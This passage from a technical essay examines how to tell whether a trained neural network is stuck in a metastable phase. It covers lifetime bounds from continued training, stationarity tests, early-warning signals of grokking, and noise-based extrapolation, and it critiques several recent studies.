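One exit in a single chain is enough to identify a rival phase, provided the restart confirms it. To measure how easily the sampler leaves, the engineer needs to run many chains and record the fraction that have crossed after a given number of steps. That fraction depends on the sampler's temperature and noise, so converting it into a lifetime under SGD would require knowing how the sampler's noise compares with SGD's.

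## What can be learned by training for longer?

An engineer can measure the lifetime of a phase under SGD directly by resuming training and counting how many networks leave the phase. Even if none leave, the result puts an upper bound on the rate at which they do.

### Bounding the wait

If a network leaves its phase at a constant rate of r per step, the probability that it is still there after t steps is exp(−r·t). For independent runs these probabilities multiply, so the chance that none leaves is exp(−r·N), where N is the total number of extra steps across all runs. This chance is 5% when r·N is about 3, so if no run leaves, the 95% upper bound on r is about 3/N.

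Ten runs of a million extra steps each give N = 10 million, so the mean wait is at least about 3.3 million steps. But if the mean wait is 3.3 million steps, a network still has a 26% chance of leaving in the next million.

When some runs leave the phase, N includes their steps only up to when they leave. The best estimate of the rate is the number of departures divided by N, and the upper bound rises to about 4.7/N for one departure and 6.3/N for two.

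Continuing training from one checkpoint ten times, with a different order of batches each time, measures the lifetime of that particular solution. Training ten networks from different seeds instead measures how the training recipe behaves on average, and those networks may not all start in the same phase.

The engineer also needs to define when a network has left the metastable phase. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, trained small transformers on 50 sequences of parentheses to track how deeply the parentheses were nested, a task called Dyck. At the highest learning rate, held-out accuracy crossed 98% 80 to 87 times in each run. One run first reached 98% at step 900 but did not hold it for three evaluations in a row until step 11,900, so requiring three in a row makes the measured wait 13 times longer. Such a network may be moving back and forth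 between two phases.

### When the leaving rate changes with time

The 3/N bound assumes that a network's chance of leaving its phase at each step doesn't increase with the time it has spent there. This is roughly true of a network behind a barrier, but a network drifting along a valley gets closer to the exit with every step.

*An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (Opus and Lu, 2026) describes 16 networks trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113. By epoch 28,000, all of them had memorized their examples and none had generalized. If networks generalized at a constant rate, those roughly 448,000 run-epochs would imply a mean wait of at least 149,000 epochs, and at most about one network would be expected to generalize in the next 12,000. Instead, 11 of the 16 generalized between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. The other five had not generalized when training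 stopped at epoch 40,000.

The Weibull distribution, a standard model of lifetimes, allows the rate of leaving a phase to change with time. The probability of staying until time t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k is the shape. The rate is constant when k = 1, rises with time when k > 1, and falls when k < 1. The table gives the 95% lower bound on the mean wait when no run leaves, counting steps from when a network enters its phase.

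| Shape k | Leaving rate | Ten runs of 1 million steps | One run of 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 22 million | 2.2 million |
| 1 | Constant | 3.3 million | 3.3 million |
| 1.4 | Rises slowly | 2.2 million | 4.2 million |
| 15 | Rises steeply | 1.0 million | 9.0 million |

If the rate of escape from the metastable phase rises steeply during training, all networks leave after about the same number of steps. Ten runs of a million steps then give almost no information about what happens after a million steps, and one long run is far more informative. If the rate is constant, many short runs are as informative as fewer long runs with the same total number of steps.

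Grokking networks often seem to be in the bottom row. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division, using 384 combinations of settings and up to 150,000 steps. The optimizer was AdamW, a relative of SGD that scales each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients and applies weight decay separately. Kataria repeated ten of the combinations with five seeds each, and the standard deviation of the time to generalize was typically 8% of the mean and at most 18%. If a network had the same chance of generalizing at every step, the standard deviation would be roughly equal to the mean.

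Kataria also fitted a Weibull model to all 356 completed runs, including 59 that had not generalized by the end, and found a shape of 1.4. This understates how steeply the rate of generalizing rises within one combination of settings. A shape of 1.4 implies a standard deviation of 72% of the mean, while a standard deviation of 8% requires a shape of about 15. Differences between settings that the model doesn't explain probably add to the apparent randomness of the wait in the pooled fit. In all 14 runs with a clear delay for which Kataria tracked the weights, the length of the weight vector shrank steadily, as it would in a drift. By the time the network generalized, the length had fallen to a median of 42% of its value at memorization.

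Other networks look less predictable. Xu's second task was SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. At a learning rate of 0.0001, three seeds generalized at steps 6,500, 7,000 and 7,200. At 0.0005, they generalized at steps 1,800, 4,000 and 16,000. The standard deviation of these later times was about equal to their mean, as it would be if the network had a constant probability of generalizing at each step. Three seeds are too few to identify the mechanism, but the results show that an estimate of k from one learning rate may not hold at another.

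A network behind a barrier takes time to reach a constant escape rate. *Approaching equilibrium and the distribution of clusters* (2007) examines this delay in a model magnet after a sudden change in the magnetic field. The magnetization and energy settled well before the escape rate became constant, because the rare fluctuations that start an escape took longer to reach their usual frequency. The moment a training curve goes flat is therefore a poor time to start measuring how long a network takes to escape.

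### Settings that change the question

Continued training measures the lifetime under the settings used for the extra steps, and engineers are often tempted to change those settings.

The learning rate is the easiest setting to change by accident, because many schedules lower it toward zero by the end of training. If a network is trained further at a rate of zero, it can't move, so any phase seems permanent. At a small rate it moves slowly, and if it must cross a barrier to leave its phase, halving the rate can make the wait thousands of times longer.

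Drift slows down much less. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) gives a formula for networks trained with AdamW:

delay ≈ log(V_mem / V*) / (2·κ·η·λ)

V_mem and V* measure the size of the weights when the network memorizes and when it generalizes, κ is a constant for the architecture, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. Under the formula, halving the learning rate doubles the delay. The formula's typical error was 18 to 23% on sets of 26 to 46 cases. Kataria's sweep suggests a weaker dependence, in which a learning rate ten times lower makes generalization take only about three times as long. But Kataria fitted this dependence only to the runs that generalized within 150,000 steps, and leaving out the slowest runs makes it look weaker than it is.

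Changing the weight decay can keep a network in a metastable phase that it would otherwise have left. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, none of six networks generalized after the experimenters froze either the size of the weights or the weight decay, while all three networks they left alone did. A change in weight decay can also change which phase is in equilibrium. If a network leaves the memorizing phase after an engineer raises the decay from 0.1 to 1.0, that phase was probably not the equilibrium at 1.0, but it may have been at 0.1.

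Kataria conjectures that memorization is a stable resting point of training below a weight decay of about 1.0. Nearly every combination at or above that value generalized, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. However, Kataria's scaling law predicts that lowering the decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes the wait for generalization about 4.4 times longer, so some of the runs that failed at 0.1 may have needed more than 150,000 steps.

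Adding training examples increases n, which can change the ranking of the phases, as it does for the toy autoencoder's 5-gon. If a network leaves a phase only after it receives new examples, that phase may have been the equilibrium for the data it had. But more data can also speed up a transition that would have happened without it. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the share of the table used for training cut the time to generalize about fourfold.

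To test whether a run was metastable, an engineer should resume it with the same data, weight decay and learning rate. Restoring the optimizer's internal state, such as its running averages of past gradients, also helps, because restarting from the weights alone introduces a disturbance that was absent from the original run.

### Tests of stationarity

Training for longer takes a lot of compute, so a test that shows from a short stretch of training whether the network has settled would be useful. Yaida (2018), in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent*, derived one that needs no assumptions about the shape of the loss or the noise.

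Let w be the weights, g the gradient on the current batch and η the learning rate. One step of SGD changes the squared length of the weight vector as follows:

|w − η·g|² = |w|² − 2η·(w·g) + η²·|g|²

If the distribution of the weights no longer changes, the average of |w|² is the same before and after the step, so the last two terms must cancel on average. This gives

average of w·g = (η/2) × average of |g|²

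The gradient shrinks the weights, which balances the growth caused by random steps. Both effects are easy to record during training. Yaida averaged each over the second half of the run so far, to exclude early training, and compared the two averages.

The two sides converged for a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and for a convolutional network trained on small color photographs, though they took longer to agree after Yaida lowered the learning rate. Yaida then used the test to set the learning rate automatically, cutting it by 10% whenever the two sides agreed to within 1%. This reached accuracies comparable to a schedule set by hand. Yaida's networks used weight decay. Without it, the two sides may never agree, because weights trained to classify examples can keep growing forever.

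A metastable network passes this test. We can see why by adding up the first equation over T steps instead of assuming stationarity:

average of w·g − (η/2) × average of |g|² = (|w_start|² − |w_end|²) / (2ηT)

This identity is exact for plain SGD. The mismatch between its two sides depends only on how much the squared length of the weights changed from start to end. If the squared length stays within fixed limits, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to 1/T, whether or not a better phase exists elsewhere. The calculation uses only the region the network has visited, so the test can show only that the network has reached a balance within that region.

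Yaida called the relations "necessary but not sufficient" for stationarity. Yaida also expected SGD to have several stationary distributions at small learning rates, "disconnected ponds" around different minima, which merge as the learning rate rises.

The test is more useful for detecting drift. Dividing the mismatch by the right-hand side of Yaida's relation gives the change in |w|² per step as a fraction of the squared step length. If the steps have length 0.01, a tolerance of 1% detects any drift in |w|² faster than one millionth per step, or 1 unit over a million steps. In Kataria's runs, |w|² probably shrinks much faster than that, although AdamW needs its own version of the relation. With any optimizer, an engineer can also plot the length of the weight vector. Neither method detects drift along a valley if the length stays the same.

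Metastable physical systems look settled. In *Dynamic metastability in the two-dimensional Potts ferromagnet* (2007), a study of a model magnet, the measured quantities stay constant between an early relaxation time and the much later time when the phase decays. *Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem for Metastable Systems* proves a version of the classical theorem that relates a system's spontaneous fluctuations to its response to a small push. This version holds in a metastable state for times shorter than a new phase takes to form. The proof requires detailed balance, meaning that every move is as frequent as its reverse. SGD generally violates this condition, but Yaida's relation doesn't require it.

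*Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) applies the classical fluctuation-dissipation theorem to SGD in linear regression without regularization. The dynamics change from equilibrium to non-equilibrium once the model is complex enough to fit the training data exactly. But the loss in linear regression is shaped like a bowl or trough, with no separate minima, so a violation there can't come from a barrier between phases. We therefore can't tell whether a network is metastable just from whether the theorem holds.

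To test the balance between phases, the engineer has to observe moves in both directions. If networks leave phase A at a rate a and return from phase B at a rate b, SGD spends a fraction b/(a + b) of its time in A in the long run. With a = 3 × 10⁻⁷ and b = 3 × 10⁻⁹, that fraction is about 1%. Measuring b requires starting some runs in B, so the test works only when the engineer already has a rival solution.

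### The commutator defect

There might also be signs that a network is about to leave a metastable phase. For example, the local learning coefficient of a grokking network peaks before held-out accuracy rises. In 2026, Yongzhong Xu proposed another sign, based on the order in which SGD processes its batches.

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu takes two random batches, A and B, and makes one small gradient step on each, first in the order A, B and then, from the same starting weights, in the order B, A. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the step lengths:

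D = |w_AB − w_BA| / (|η·g_A| · |η·g_B|)

If the gradients don't change from place to place, the order makes no difference and D is zero. To leading order in the step size,

D ≈ |H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B| / (|g_A| · |g_B|)

where H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives of the loss on each batch, which describe its curvature. Xu interprets a rise in D as a rise in curvature. But the gradient appears once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so D also doubles if the gradients halve and the curvature stays the same. After a network memorizes its examples, its gradients usually shrink. Its curvature often shrinks too, which may cancel part of the effect, but the defect alone can't separate the two.

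Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 weights on six arithmetic operations modulo 97. With weight decay, the models grokked four of the operations but not the other two. Xu defined the onset as the first measurement where the defect exceeded both 20 and ten times its early value. In all 12 runs that generalized, the onset came 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average) before held-out accuracy reached 90%, which happened between about steps 1,900 and 3,400, depending on the operation.

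Xu also reports that a single direction accounts for 68 to 83% of the variation in the attention weights during training, and that the defect vectors are almost exactly perpendicular to the main directions of travel. The near-perpendicularity alone means little, because in a space of 290,000 dimensions nearly any vector is almost perpendicular to any two dozen directions. Xu therefore compared the main directions with random ones and found that the main directions captured 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the defect. Xu concludes that training stays in a narrow subspace while curvature builds up around it, and that the network generalizes when it escapes that subspace.

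#### Interventions

Xu tested this account by interfering with training after step 500. In one experiment, Xu kept the part of each gradient that lay along the main directions of travel and weakened the rest. Weakening the rest by 75% delayed generalization by 600 to 800 steps, or 20 to 25%. Removing it entirely stopped all 12 networks from generalizing. When Xu kept random directions instead, weakening the rest had almost no effect, but removing it also prevented generalization, since the optimizer could then move in only 16 dimensions.

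Random directions are a weak comparison because they contain almost none of the gradient. Weakening the gradient outside them shrinks nearly all of it by the same factor, and AdamW largely cancels such a change because it divides its steps by the gradient's recent size. The experiment shows that changing the relative weight of different directions slows generalization, but it doesn't isolate curvature as the cause.

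In another experiment, Xu pushed the weights along the defect's direction every 50 steps, with pushes 50 to 500 times the size of an ordinary gradient step. All 27 networks still generalized at about the usual time, step 3,200. In these networks, the defect looks more like a sign that generalization is coming than a cause of it.

In the follow-up study, a single push cut the time to generalize on the parenthesis task from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, a large push prevented generalization within the allotted steps, but repeatedly adding small amounts of noise sped it up. Xu reports a 32% gain over the fastest ordinary run, but the step counts given, 8,500 against 9,500, make it 11%.

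#### Does the defect predict when?

In the follow-up, the defect gave a longer warning in slower runs. Xu fits the lead time as a power of the time to generalize, with exponents of 1.27 for arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for the parenthesis task. Xu argues that an exponent above 1 makes the signal most useful in slow training, where it can arrive in the first 5% of the run.

The lead time is the time to generalize minus the onset time. Even if the onset always came at step 1,000, a power-law fit of lead time against time to generalize would give an exponent above 1. The good fit therefore mostly shows that the onset comes early, not that it helps predict when the network will generalize.

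Even among runs with the same settings, the onset gives little indication of how much longer to train. On the parenthesis task at a learning rate of 0.001, the onset came at step 200 for all three seeds, but they generalized at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. On SCAN at 0.0005, two seeds both had an onset at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. On the parenthesis task at 0.0001, the seed with the earliest onset, at step 1,000, was the last to generalize, at step 44,000.

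### Comparing independent networks

The defect describes one network at a time, but Opus and Lu compared networks with different seeds. They borrowed the method from the study of disordered magnets, where physicists simulate several independent copies, or replicas, of the same system and measure the similarity, or overlap, of each pair. The overlaps cluster around a single value if all copies settle into essentially one state, and they spread out or form several groups if there are many distinct states.

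Opus and Lu trained 64 networks in four sets of 16. Three sets were trained on 25%, 30% and 40% of the addition table modulo 113, respectively. The fourth, a control, was trained on random answers, so there was no general rule to learn. Training stopped once a network had kept at least 99% held-out accuracy for 1,000 epochs, or at epoch 40,000. No network in the 25% set generalized, but 11 in the 30% set and all 16 in the 40% set did. Each set used a different random split of the table, so Opus and Lu caution that the split may account for part of the difference.

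Swapping a network's hidden units doesn't change what it computes, so equivalent networks can have very different lists of weights. Opus and Lu therefore tried to match up the units of each pair before calculating the overlap. Under their preregistered rule, the result would count only if 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic agreed to within one part in a million. Only the 40% set had enough networks with checkpoints both before and after the change, and all 120 of its pairs failed this test, so the outcome was "undetermined".

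The precision rule was almost bound to fail, so its failure is weak evidence about the networks. Opus and Lu estimate that ordinary rounding in a sum over 227,313 weights produces errors about 57 times the permitted tolerance. They found a more serious fault in the matching step. Their code rearranged the weights but not the biases, so the rearranged network no longer computed the same function. Their check missed this because it used the same faulty code to scramble and restore a network.

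Because of these faults, the numbers are only suggestive. The standard deviation of the overlaps increased about 5.6-fold, from 0.0044 on the memorization plateau to 0.0247 after generalization. A statistical test for more than one group of overlaps found no clear change, but Opus and Lu later calculated that it had no power to detect differences of the size they simulated. They also did not compare the overlaps of the control networks at matching epochs, so continued training with weight decay could have widened the spread by itself.

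Comparing networks' predictions instead of their weights avoids the matching fault. On the plateau, two networks in the 40% set agreed on only 2.3% of the held-out sums, against 0.9% expected by chance. After generalizing, they agreed on all of them because both were perfectly accurate. Disagreement between seeds on new inputs takes little compute to measure and is a sign that the training data have not determined the solution. But networks trained on random answers have no shared rule to learn, so they should disagree no matter how long they train. Disagreement therefore can't show that a network is about to leave the plateau.

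### How often would the alarm be false?

An early sign that a network will leave its phase is useful only if it appears less often in networks that stay. To test this, researchers need to count how many networks that never leave show the sign.

| Sign | Networks that left | Networks that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Commutator defect, arithmetic | Rose early in 12 of 12 | Also rose, to 30–50 times its early value, on two operations |
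| Commutator defect, SCAN and parentheses | Rose early in all but one or two of 27 | Six controls without weight decay; no count of alarms |
| Gap between update directions | Fell in 12 of 12 | Did not fall in 11 of 11 controls without weight decay |
| Length of the weights | Shrank in 14 of 14 | No comparison |
| Spread of replica overlaps | Rose in the one set measured | Controls trained, but overlaps not compared |

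Xu acknowledges that, in arithmetic, the defect also passed ten times its early value, the relative part of the rule for an onset, on operations that never led to generalization. The curves for the two groups overlapped early in training and separated only later. Every run that generalized reached at least 513 times its early value, and no other run exceeded 47 times. Xu therefore describes the defect as a sign that the loss landscape is reorganizing, not as a way to tell in advance which networks will generalize. The defect also rose by a comparable amount in networks trained on the same operations without weight decay.

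The follow-up reports "no false positives" because none of its six control networks generalized. But a false positive would be a control in which the alarm went off, and Xu doesn't count those. The alarm also missed a SCAN run that generalized at step 2,500 without any detectable onset. For the parenthesis task, the study reports 15 generalizing runs with an early onset in one place and 14 in another.

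The gap between update directions looks like a better signal. Xu collects ten successive changes to the weights, finds the main directions among them, and measures the gap in strength between the second and third. This gap shrank about 40-fold on average before generalization. Among 12 controls trained without weight decay, it shrank in only one, and that network did generalize, at step 41,700. That control also shows that a network that seems stuck in a phase may still leave it with more training.

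However, all these controls lacked weight decay, while all the networks that generalized on schedule had it, so a quantity that only responds to weight decay would separate the two groups just as well. A fairer control would train the same architecture with the same weight decay on random answers, as Opus and Lu did, or on operations that the network doesn't learn to generalize.

The number of controls also matters. If none of six controls triggers a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same reasoning as the 3/N bound but in a form suited to small numbers. With 11 controls the limit is 24%, and it takes 59 controls without an alarm to bring it below 5%.

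These rates matter most when metastable networks are uncommon. Suppose 10% of finished networks are metastable, and a sign appears in 11 out of 12 of them but has a false-alarm rate of 39%. Then only about one in five networks with the sign is metastable. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about two in three would be.

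## What can be learned by adding noise?

A network may take far more steps to leave its phase than anyone can practically run. Adding noise usually shortens the wait. If the wait depends on the noise in a regular way, an engineer can measure short waits at high noise and use them to calculate the long wait at the noise used in training.

The escape law for crossing a barrier supplies the regularity. For a ridge of height h and a temperature T,

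log(waiting time) = constant + h/T

Chemists call this the Arrhenius law and use it to predict how fast reactions run when heated. With the usual estimate of SGD's temperature, the logarithm of the waiting time should be linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with a steeper slope for a higher ridge. If h/T is 10 at the training noise, doubling T cuts the factor exp(h/T) from about 22,000 to 148.

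### Extrapolating from noisier runs

The test has four steps:

1. Resume the finished network many times at several noise levels above the training level. Reduce the batch size before touching the learning rate, because a higher learning rate also lengthens every step.
2. Record when each run leaves the phase, judged by its behavior.
3. Check that the waits at each level look random in the right way. As *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons* (2026) notes, escape times over a barrier follow an exponential distribution, so the median should be about 69% of the mean. In a steady drift the two nearly coincide.
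4. Plot the logarithm of the mean wait against batch size divided by learning rate, fit a line, and extend it to the training settings.

Suppose a network trained with batches of 256, h/T was 10, and the constant corresponds to 1,000 steps.

| Batch size | Noise relative to training | Mean wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 12,000 |
| 85 | 3 | 28,000 |
| 102 | 2.5 | 55,000 |
| 128 | 2 | 148,000 |
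| 256 | 1 | 22 million |

Twenty runs at each of the four higher noise levels take about 4.9 million steps in total, whereas a single escape at the training noise takes 22 million on average. But with 20 runs, each mean wait has a standard error of about 22%, and after extrapolation the 95% range for the wait at the training noise extends a factor of 4.6 in either direction. That is still precise enough to distinguish a lifetime of millions of steps from one of thousands.

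The line is only approximately straight because, in the version of the escape law for degenerate minima, the wait also contains the factor T^(λ − d/2), where λ is the LLC of the phase and d is the number of weights. If λ − d/2 is −9, doubling the temperature shortens the wait by a factor of 512 through this term alone. The true curve then bends below the fitted line at low noise, so the extrapolated wait is too long. The law also assumes that the ridge is much higher than the temperature, which is barely true in the first row of the table, where h/T is 2.5.

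Sometimes adding noise hardly speeds up the escape. That suggests there is no ridge in the loss, but the network could still be stuck behind a narrow passage, which lengthens the escape time mostly by a constant factor. Escape routes without a ridge may be common. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review evidence that separately trained networks often have a high ridge on the straight line between them but are also connected by a curved path of low loss. A ridge measured along the straight line therefore overstates how far the network has to climb.

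### A model with one feature

A deep linear network shows how barriers arise and what noise does to them. Suppose it multiplies its input by three weight matrices in a row, and the data contain one feature, a pattern linking inputs to outputs, of strength 0.8. Let s be the strength with which the network has learned the feature, and b the weight decay. The loss including the decay penalty is

E(s) = ½·(s − 0.8)² + 1.5·b·s^(2/3)

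The first term is the error. The second is the penalty from weight decay. A network with L matrices needs a total squared weight of at least L·s^(2/L) to produce a feature of strength s, a result that *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) builds on. Weight decay adds b/2 to the loss for each unit of squared weight, so the second term is 1.5·b·s^(2/3) when L is 3.

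The penalty rises infinitely steeply at s = 0, so the state with no feature is a local minimum for every positive b. Its loss is always 0.320. The other minimum, where the network has learned the feature, depends on b.

| Weight decay b | Loss with the feature | Barrier to learning it | Barrier to losing it | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.123 | 0.0008 | 0.198 | With the feature |
| 0.2 | 0.233 | 0.006 | 0.094 | With the feature |
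| 0.295 | 0.320 | 0.022 | 0.022 | Tie |
| 0.32 | 0.340 | 0.028 | 0.009 | Without it |
| 0.351 | State vanishes | – | – | Without it |

At b = 0.2, a network without the feature is metastable, and its loss has to rise by only 0.006 for it to reach a state whose loss is 0.087 lower. For b between 0.295 and 0.351, a network that has learned the feature is metastable instead.

This produces hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as its current settings. Without noise, a network that has learned the feature keeps it as b rises past the tie at 0.295, until the learned state vanishes at 0.351. If b then falls, the network stays at s = 0 all the way down.

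Noise narrows this loop. Suppose T = 0.001, and measure time in units of the wait without a barrier. If the engineer holds each value of b for 1,000 units, the network loses the feature at about b = 0.325 on the way up and regains it at about 0.205 on the way down. Holding each value for a million units moves the two points to about 0.309 and 0.257. The phases tie at a value of b that is inside both loops but not in the middle of either, so the midpoint of a measured loop is a poor estimate of it.

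An engineer can run the same sweep on a trained network by slowly raising and lowering the weight decay while tracking an order parameter, such as test accuracy. If the network behaves differently at the original weight decay depending on the direction of the sweep, it can stay in either of two phases there. The engineer can tell from the hysteresis loop which phase is in equilibrium only if the original value lies outside the loop when the sweep is slower.

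### Trapping a network on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested this mechanism on a three-matrix linear network with 170 weights. Their data had two features, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. They trained networks with a weight decay of 0.361, just enough to remove the weaker feature, then lowered it to 0.32 and continued training.

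Networks starting from random weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. The trapped networks had only one feature for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other. Networks that started with neither feature learned them one at a time and needed more than 10,000 epochs in total. All the networks trained with the same settings at this stage, so the difference came from their starting points, as hysteresis predicts.

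In another experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner trained a trapped network on only 25 examples, with a weight decay of 0.0025. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. This resembles grokking, but it didn't involve a memorizing solution, because a linear network can't memorize these noisy examples.

They then measured how the wait depends on the noise, using five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, a batch size of 64 and 50 seeds per setting. The logarithm of the wait was close to a linear function of batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit). They take this as confirmation that noise drove the networks over a barrier.

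The fit is weaker evidence of a barrier than it looks. If there were no barrier and the wait doubled whenever the learning rate halved, as in a drift from weight decay, the same five learning rates would still give R² = 0.91. A wait proportional to 1/η², as in a drift from noise, would give the same value. The observed R² of 0.991 is higher, but five points don't separate the explanations by much. The spread of waits across the 50 seeds would be a stronger test, since it should be about as large as the mean if the networks crossed a barrier.

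#### The size of the barrier

Ersoy and Wiesner estimate a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05 from the slope of the line. They calculate a barrier of 0.003 along the lowest path, about 50 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in weight space, in which the landscape is narrower at the minimum than at the pass.

This explanation doesn't explain the slope. The correction is proportional to the temperature T, so dividing it by T gives a constant, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The correction also seems to have the wrong sign, because a wide pass should make escape faster. The slope could be steep because the noise is weaker in the escape direction than on average. Ersoy and Wiesner estimated the temperature from the total noise over all directions, so if little of that noise is in the escape direction, the barrier looks higher than it is.

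#### Which state was metastable?

The paper's first two equations also disagree about the landscape. The first gives a penalty of (b/2)·s^(2/3). The second, which locates the minima, implies the 1.5·b·s^(2/3) used above, which is larger by a factor of 3, the depth of the network. The measured transitions show that the second equation applies. The network lost its features at weight decays of 0.36 and 0.42, close to the 0.351 and 0.411 that the second equation predicts, while the first would put both transitions above 1.

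If the second equation is right, the two states have equal loss at 0.295 for the weaker feature, and at 0.32 the trapped state has the lower loss, 0.320 against 0.340. The networks that "escaped" would then have moved to the state with higher loss. Ersoy and Wiesner say that the two-feature state is the global minimum at 0.32 because it vanishes only at a higher value. But they also point out that the two states have equal loss at a value below the one where the two-feature state vanishes.

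The stated barrier doesn't match either equation. At a weight decay of 0.32, the first equation gives a barrier of about 0.001, and the second gives 0.028, which would reduce the 50-fold gap to about fivefold. A figure caption gives yet another weight decay for the trapping runs, 0.03. At that value the two-feature state would clearly be better, but the barrier would be only about 0.00002.

With noise, the ranking of the states depends on their volume as well as their loss. The hidden layers can represent the second feature in many rotated versions, and this extra volume could favor the two-feature state even at 0.32. Nobody has estimated the size of this effect. The experiment therefore shows that networks can stay in one state for a long time and then switch, but it doesn't show that the new state is the equilibrium phase.

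The trapping runs also used a learning rate η of 0.08, which is 16 to 160 times higher than in the runs for the fitted line. Even if the wait scaled only with 1/η, it would grow from 5,500 epochs to between 88,000 and 880,000 at the lower rates, and a barrier would lengthen it much further. Ersoy and Wiesner don't reconcile the two sets of runs. Repeating the experiment with a weight decay of 0.2, where either version of the equation favors the two-feature state, would remove most of the ambiguity.

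### Networks that leave their equilibrium phase

Noise can also drive a network out of its equilibrium phase, making that phase look metastable when it isn't. An LLC sampler that runs too hot can cause the same error.

The toy autoencoder's 6-gon is the equilibrium phase at 1,000 examples. Raising the temperature fivefold lowers the effective number of examples to 200, where the 5-gon is the equilibrium phase. A network that can cross between the two should then leave the 6-gon, even though the 6-gon was not metastable before the heating. Raising the temperature by a factor of about 1.7 is enough to favor the 5-gon over the 6-gon.

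The engineer can guard against this by measuring escapes in both directions. Suppose a network can be in phase A or phase B, and the fitted lines are log(wait) = 5 + 12/T for leaving A and log(wait) = 1 + 20/T for leaving B, where T is the noise level and T = 1 is the level used in training.

| Temperature | Mean wait in A | Mean wait in B | Phase that holds networks longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,000 | 400 | A |
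| 3 | 8,100 | 2,100 | A |
| 2 | 60,000 | 60,000 | Tie |
| 1 | 24 million | 1.3 billion | B |

At four times the training noise, networks leave B much sooner than A, which makes B look metastable. At the training noise, however, they would spend about 55 times as long in B as in A. The result reverses because B is deeper, with a higher ridge around it, while A has more room inside, and depth matters less relative to room as the noise increases.

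The engineer could not have learned this from the wait in B alone. Measuring both waits at several temperatures is enough, provided the lines stay straight, and it requires no estimate of the LLC or the posterior. But the engineer must already have networks in both phases. Cooling the network again after it leaves B is less reliable, because it may get stuck in A as the noise falls.

*Nonreversible Gauge Fields in Fokker–Planck Dynamics* (2026) applies the escape law to both the unwanted phase and the favorable one, and concludes that a useful temperature must be high enough to leave the first but low enough to remain in the second. In the one-feature model with b = 0.2, leaving the state without the feature within 1,000 units of time requires a temperature of at least about 0.0009, and staying in the better state for a million units requires one below 0.0068, so any temperature between these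 limits works. At the tie, where both barriers are 0.022, leaving within 1,000 units requires at least 0.0031 and staying for a million requires less than 0.0016, so no temperature does both.

High noise also makes phases harder to recognize because it spreads the weights further around each minimum. After a high-noise run, the engineer should briefly train a copy of the network at low noise before deciding which phase the network is in.

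### SGD's noise is not thermal

The escape law assumes noise that is equally strong everywhere and in every direction, which SGD's noise is not.

#### Noise that depends on the loss

Gradients from different batches differ less when the network fits every example well. In *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021) derived that, for a squared-error loss, the noise near a minimum is proportional to the loss. They found that this held roughly in image classifiers late in training.

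This changes the escape law. Let L* be the loss at the minimum, L_s the loss at the top of the pass, B the batch size, η the learning rate and h* the curvature at the minimum in the direction of escape. To leading order,

waiting time ∝ (L_s / L*)^(B/(η·h*))

The wait now depends on the ratio of the losses, whereas in the thermal law it depends on their difference. If the exponent is 10, a climb from 0.01 to 0.03 multiplies the wait by about 59,000, but an equal climb from 1.01 to 1.03 multiplies it by only 1.2. The full formula also has a term that shortens the wait when there are many sharply curved directions.

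Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a small classifier that had settled at a loss of 0.035. They continued training and measured how long the loss took to first exceed various thresholds, averaged over 100 runs. The times followed a power law, as predicted. However, the network didn't have to cross an actual barrier in this test. They also chose the number of sharp directions, 9, to fit the data, although their separate estimate was about 10.

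The logarithm of this waiting time is again linear in B/η, so a straight line like Ersoy and Wiesner's can't show that the noise is thermal. The extrapolation to the training noise still works, but the slope no longer gives the height of the ridge.

The formula also implies that a network with zero loss never escapes its phase, because every batch then has zero gradient and the noise disappears. Such a network may stay forever in a phase that it would leave quickly under thermal noise. Adding random noise to the weights is therefore a different experiment from reducing the batch size. Added noise can reveal that another phase exists, but the escape times don't carry over to ordinary training. Weight decay complicates this because it keeps the loss from reaching exactly zero, so some batch noise remains.

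An earlier simulation gave a similar result. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) compared how often three methods escaped from a minimum of a two-weight loss in 100 attempts of 500 steps. Noise that grew with the loss reproduced SGD's escape rate, but Langevin noise of constant strength did not.

#### Jumps in one direction only

In some networks, SGD can switch phases in only one direction. Wang and Jacot studied deep linear networks trained with weight decay to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. The minima differ in rank, the number of independent features in the network's answer. Wang and Jacot proved that, for a small enough learning rate and weight decay, SGD always has some chance of jumping to a lower rank and no chance of jumping back.

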